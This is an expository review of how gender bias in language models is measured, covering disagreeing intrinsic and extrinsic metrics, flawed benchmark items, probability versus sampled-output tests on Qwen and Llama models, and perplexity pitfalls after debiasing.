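An equalising loss can make "he" and "she" equally likely after "nurse" but could still leave the model describing nurses as gentle and engineers as brilliant. Garimella and colleagues found clusters of such associations in BERT after training it with the loss.

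### Measures that disagree

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in word vectors predicts bias in systems that use them. They measured the vectors' bias with WEAT, the test SEAT is based on, which checks, for example, whether words about careers are closer to male words than to female words. They then made the vectors more or less biased, built a new system on each version to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how much the system's accuracy differed between genders.

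Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, no relationship held for every task. The clearest relationship was in the pronoun task, where word2vec vectors gave a moderate positive correlation but fastText vectors gave none. For English hate speech, the correlation with the gender gap in the share of hate speech detected was positive when researchers changed the bias by altering the finished vectors, and negative when they altered the training text.

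Some of this disagreement is because the two measures use different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with the same words for both measures. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even vectors with a perfect WEAT score of zero left a difference of about 0.1 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the pronoun test.

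Results also depend on the sentences used to measure bias. An earlier study found a strong correlation between bias inside a model and bias in its decisions, but it used the same dataset to measure both. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured the internal bias on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025, so one measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other).

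Small changes to a template can have a similar effect. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) ranked random groups of ten occupations by bias, using BERT's vectors for sentences built from templates such as "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there". These two templates contain the same words and should add no meaning of their own, so their rankings should have agreed, but the correlation between them was slightly negative.

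Delobelle and colleagues also tested whether several bias scores for five models correlated with the models' gender gap in predicting professions from biographies. Some scores correlated strongly, and CrowS-Pairs less so. They conclude that current measures do not correlate with unfair treatment in applications. Five models are too few to support such a general conclusion, because a correlation across five must exceed 0.88 in size to be statistically significant. Their advice to test the application itself is still sound.

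None of these experiments involved generated text. An equalising loss also acts on next-token probabilities, which affect the text much more directly than word vectors do, because a model writes by drawing words from them. The studies are therefore a reason to be cautious about SEAT scores in particular, but they don't show that changing the probabilities has no effect.

### Faulty test items

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use probabilities, but many of their items are flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined both, along with two pronoun tests, WinoBias and Winogender. They found that the benchmarks often don't make clear what they measure, and catalogued ambiguities and unstated assumptions about what counts as a stereotype.

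The CrowS-Pairs item about an unexpected discovery shows how this can affect a score. The version with "female astrophysicist" is a recognisable sexist remark, but hardly anyone would write the version with "male". A model can assign the first version a higher probability because it has learned which remarks people make, without being any more likely to write stories about male scientists. With 50 as the ideal score, that knowledge counts as bias.

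These scores also vary a good deal by chance. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, so a model with no overall preference could easily score anywhere from 44 to 56. Many reported improvements are smaller than that. Comparing two models on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty, but only if the researchers publish how many individual answers changed.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compared five methods, including CDA, under the same protocol and found that debiasing tends to make models worse at modelling language. StereoSet's two scores therefore need to appear together.

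*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) finds a similar mismatch for social status. It also notes, in its review of earlier research, that a model's score on an association test can change while its behaviour stays the same.

### Probabilities and samples in newer models

For the same Qwen and Llama models, Jiang and colleagues read the probabilities of "male" and "female" at the first position of the answer and counted genders in 100 sampled answers per occupation. The table shows the average distance from 50/50 on each measure, which can be at most 0.5.

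| Model and training | British, probabilities | British, samples | American, probabilities | American, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Original | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Steering token | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| Original | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
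| Steering token | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

For the American occupations, the two measures have a correlation of 0.91 over all four of Jiang and colleagues' models, each in the three versions shown. For the British occupations it is only 0.20, so the paper's description of the measures as consistent holds only for the American ones. Both kinds of training moved Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities for British occupations further from even but made its sampled answers much more balanced, so anyone who checked only the probabilities would have concluded that the training had failed.

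If a test covered every position in every possible answer, the probabilities would predict exactly how often each answer is sampled. This test covers only the first position, but an answer doesn't have to begin with "male" or "female". If it begins "The nurse is", the gender comes later and depends on probabilities the test doesn't measure. The same problem affects any score that uses a single position, including the probes researchers have used to evaluate equalising losses.

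Even balanced short answers, as the same experiment showed, did not lead to balanced stories.

### Is Llama-3.1-8B balanced or not?

Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seem to contradict each other. In 2025, Shrestha and Srinivasan found no gender bias relative to an even split. Their score of 0.0008 corresponds to a split of about 53/47 in a typical occupation. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues found an average error of 0.342 for British occupations, equivalent to a split of 84/16. The standard deviation across occupations was only 0.12, so a few extreme occupations can't account for the high average.

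The main cause is probably the way Shrestha and Srinivasan turn sentence losses into shares. They calculate the shares from totals of e^(−loss) and describe the loss as reflecting perplexity. This suggests that they average the loss over the tokens in each sentence instead of summing it, which makes large differences look small.

Suppose "she applied for the position of nurse" is six times as likely as the same sentence with "he", and that each version has eight tokens. The log-probability gap is log 6, or 1.79. Averaging over the eight tokens reduces it to 0.22, and e^0.22 is about 1.25, so a split of 86/14 looks like 56/44. By the same arithmetic, the published 53/47 would correspond to about 71/29 before averaging.

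Their results for other models support this explanation. Five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters all scored between 0.0004 and 0.002, so they appeared almost perfectly balanced. The BERT-type models, whose scores used the probability of a single word instead of a sentence loss, showed clear bias.

The prompts also differ. Shrestha and Srinivasan's sentences put the gendered word first, so their score depends on how likely "nurse" is after "she" and on how common "she" is at the start of a sentence. Jiang and colleagues name the occupation and ask for the gender, which forces the model to choose. Shrestha and Srinivasan also used 11 word pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", and different occupations.

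Sampling does not cause the discrepancy. For the British occupations, Llama's first-token probabilities were 0.30 away from an even split before any sampling. Drawing 100 answers adds some noise, but far too little to give a balanced model an error of 0.342.

The studies measured different things, and the 2026 result is the better guide to what a user will see. Llama's stories had an error of 0.36, so the finding of "no bias" does not mean that it writes about men and women equally often. To settle the matter, someone would need to score Shrestha and Srinivasan's sentences with summed log-probabilities and count genders in samples for the same occupations.

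If the losses are averages over tokens, training on them could also go far past the target while appearing to fall short of it. After training towards labour statistics, Llama's score for heavily male occupations corresponded to about 32% women in a job where women hold 10%. For an eight-token sentence, a 32% share on the averaged scale means that the "he" version is about 400 times as likely as the "she" version, whereas a true 10% share would make it nine times as likely.

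### Keeping the test separate from the training target

Gradient descent changes the model in whatever way lowers the loss. If a test measures the same quantity as the loss, as Qian and colleagues' occupation probe nearly did, a good result shows little more than that the optimisation worked.

The first safeguard is to test the model on new material. Shrestha and Srinivasan held out occupations and templates, but not gendered words. A model could pass such a test by balancing "he" and "she" and still call every engineer "Mr Carter". Testing with titles and first names that are absent from the training list would reveal this.

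New templates cannot fully replace ordinary text. Liang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect gender in the text that a language model conditions on during generation. When trained only on simple templates, the classifier was 91.4% accurate on templates but only 53.6% accurate on sentences from Wikipedia, Reddit and other real sources. Adding real sentences to the training data raised accuracy on the real sentences to 61.2%.

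Results can also depend on the subject of the prompt. Liang and colleagues' debiasing method reduced GPT-2's gender gap in negative regard from 0.160 to 0.003 for prompts about respect. For prompts about occupations, the gap fell less, from 0.084 to 0.034, and the gap in positive regard rose slightly.

Sampled text is the most direct evidence, but the sampling settings have to stay the same. In their 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues generated text from GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet using several methods. One was beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step and outputs the most probable one at the end. It produced the least biased text on three of their bias measures, but also the least varied. None of the bias measures took variety into account, so a model that repeats itself can look fair. Reporting the number of different words in the samples would help detect this.

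Human raters can notice things that no word list covers, such as a woman whose only role in a story is as someone's wife. They should rate texts about both genders without knowing which model wrote each one, and the models should include a control that had the same extra training without the bias loss. Differences in treatment are easier to detect when researchers directly compare ratings of texts from matching prompts about different groups. Liang and colleagues had five people rate texts about religious groups for fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. After debiasing, the average rose only from 3.93 to 4.00, but the difference between ratings for matching prompts about different religions fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

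### Why average perplexity can mislead

If a fraction f of the tokens in a test text become harder to predict, and the loss on each of them rises by Δ, then

new perplexity = old perplexity × e^(f × Δ)

Suppose that 1% of the tokens are pronouns whose gender an earlier word determines, as in "My sister said that she". If training halves the probability of the correct pronoun from 0.90 to 0.45, Δ is log 2, or 0.69. Perplexity then rises by only 0.7%, for example from 20 to 20.14. But the model could produce the wrong pronoun in nearly half of these places, and readers would notice.

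Harmless changes can raise perplexity much more because they affect the probability of nearly every word. If further training on news raises a model's loss by 0.1 on each token of a Wikipedia test, its perplexity rises by 10.5%, even if it still writes correct sentences. The model now assigns more probability to the vocabulary and style of news, which may also have happened with Wang and Demberg's model. Researchers can measure the effect of the bias loss itself by comparing the model's perplexity with the control model's on held-out text from the same source as the training data.

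Perplexity can rise because debiasing has worked. Suppose the test text refers to nurses as "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. When the next word is "he" or "she", a model that predicts 90/10 has an average loss of 0.33, and a balanced model has 0.69. If a gender-swapped copy is added to the test text, the balanced model's loss stays at 0.69, but the biased model's rises to 1.20. Measuring perplexity with and without the swapped copy therefore helps to distinguish a fairer model from a damaged one.

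When researchers use perplexity to judge generated text, the scores can also reflect the biases of the model that computes them. Sheng and colleagues point out that a model trained on little African American English will rate text in that dialect as less fluent. A model trained on few examples of singular "they" could likewise give worse scores to correct sentences about a nurse who "said they were tired".

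### Checks that catch more

Damage to fluency is easier to see when models are tested on passages with many pronouns. Shrestha and Srinivasan measured language modelling on general Wikipedia text and on GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages chosen for their pronouns. Their own training losses did more damage on GAP for every model. For Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose by 6.1% on GAP and 3.0% on the general text. Both texts come from Wikipedia, so a difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap.

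Even this check combines two kinds of change. The training is meant to weaken the model's confidence in "she" after "the nurse", but weaker confidence after "my sister" is an error. Researchers therefore need to report the two kinds of context separately, as the DiFair test does. Where the context settles the gender, they should also check that the model gives the correct pronoun the higher probability, because a large gap in the wrong direction is worse than no gap.

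General benchmarks can detect broad damage only if the original model does well on them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% both before and after debiasing on a GLUE task that asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The task has two possible answers, so the model was close to guessing both times. On a task that asks whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 0.06 before and 0.07 after, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect. Neither result is evidence that debiasing left the model's English unharmed.

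Benchmarks with short answers also can't show whether a model's text still depends on the prompt. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, most of the relevant continuations disappeared while perplexity hardly changed. Raters or a second model can test for this by matching each text to the prompt that produced it. If they can no longer tell texts about sheriffs from texts about designers, the model has probably achieved equality by producing text that doesn't depend on the occupation.

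Pronoun agreement in generated text needs a separate check, since a model can get the first pronoun right and the next one wrong. Wang and Demberg found an increase from 7 to 12 mismatches per 100 sentences. Reliably testing whether an increase of that size is due to chance would take about 540 sentences from each model.
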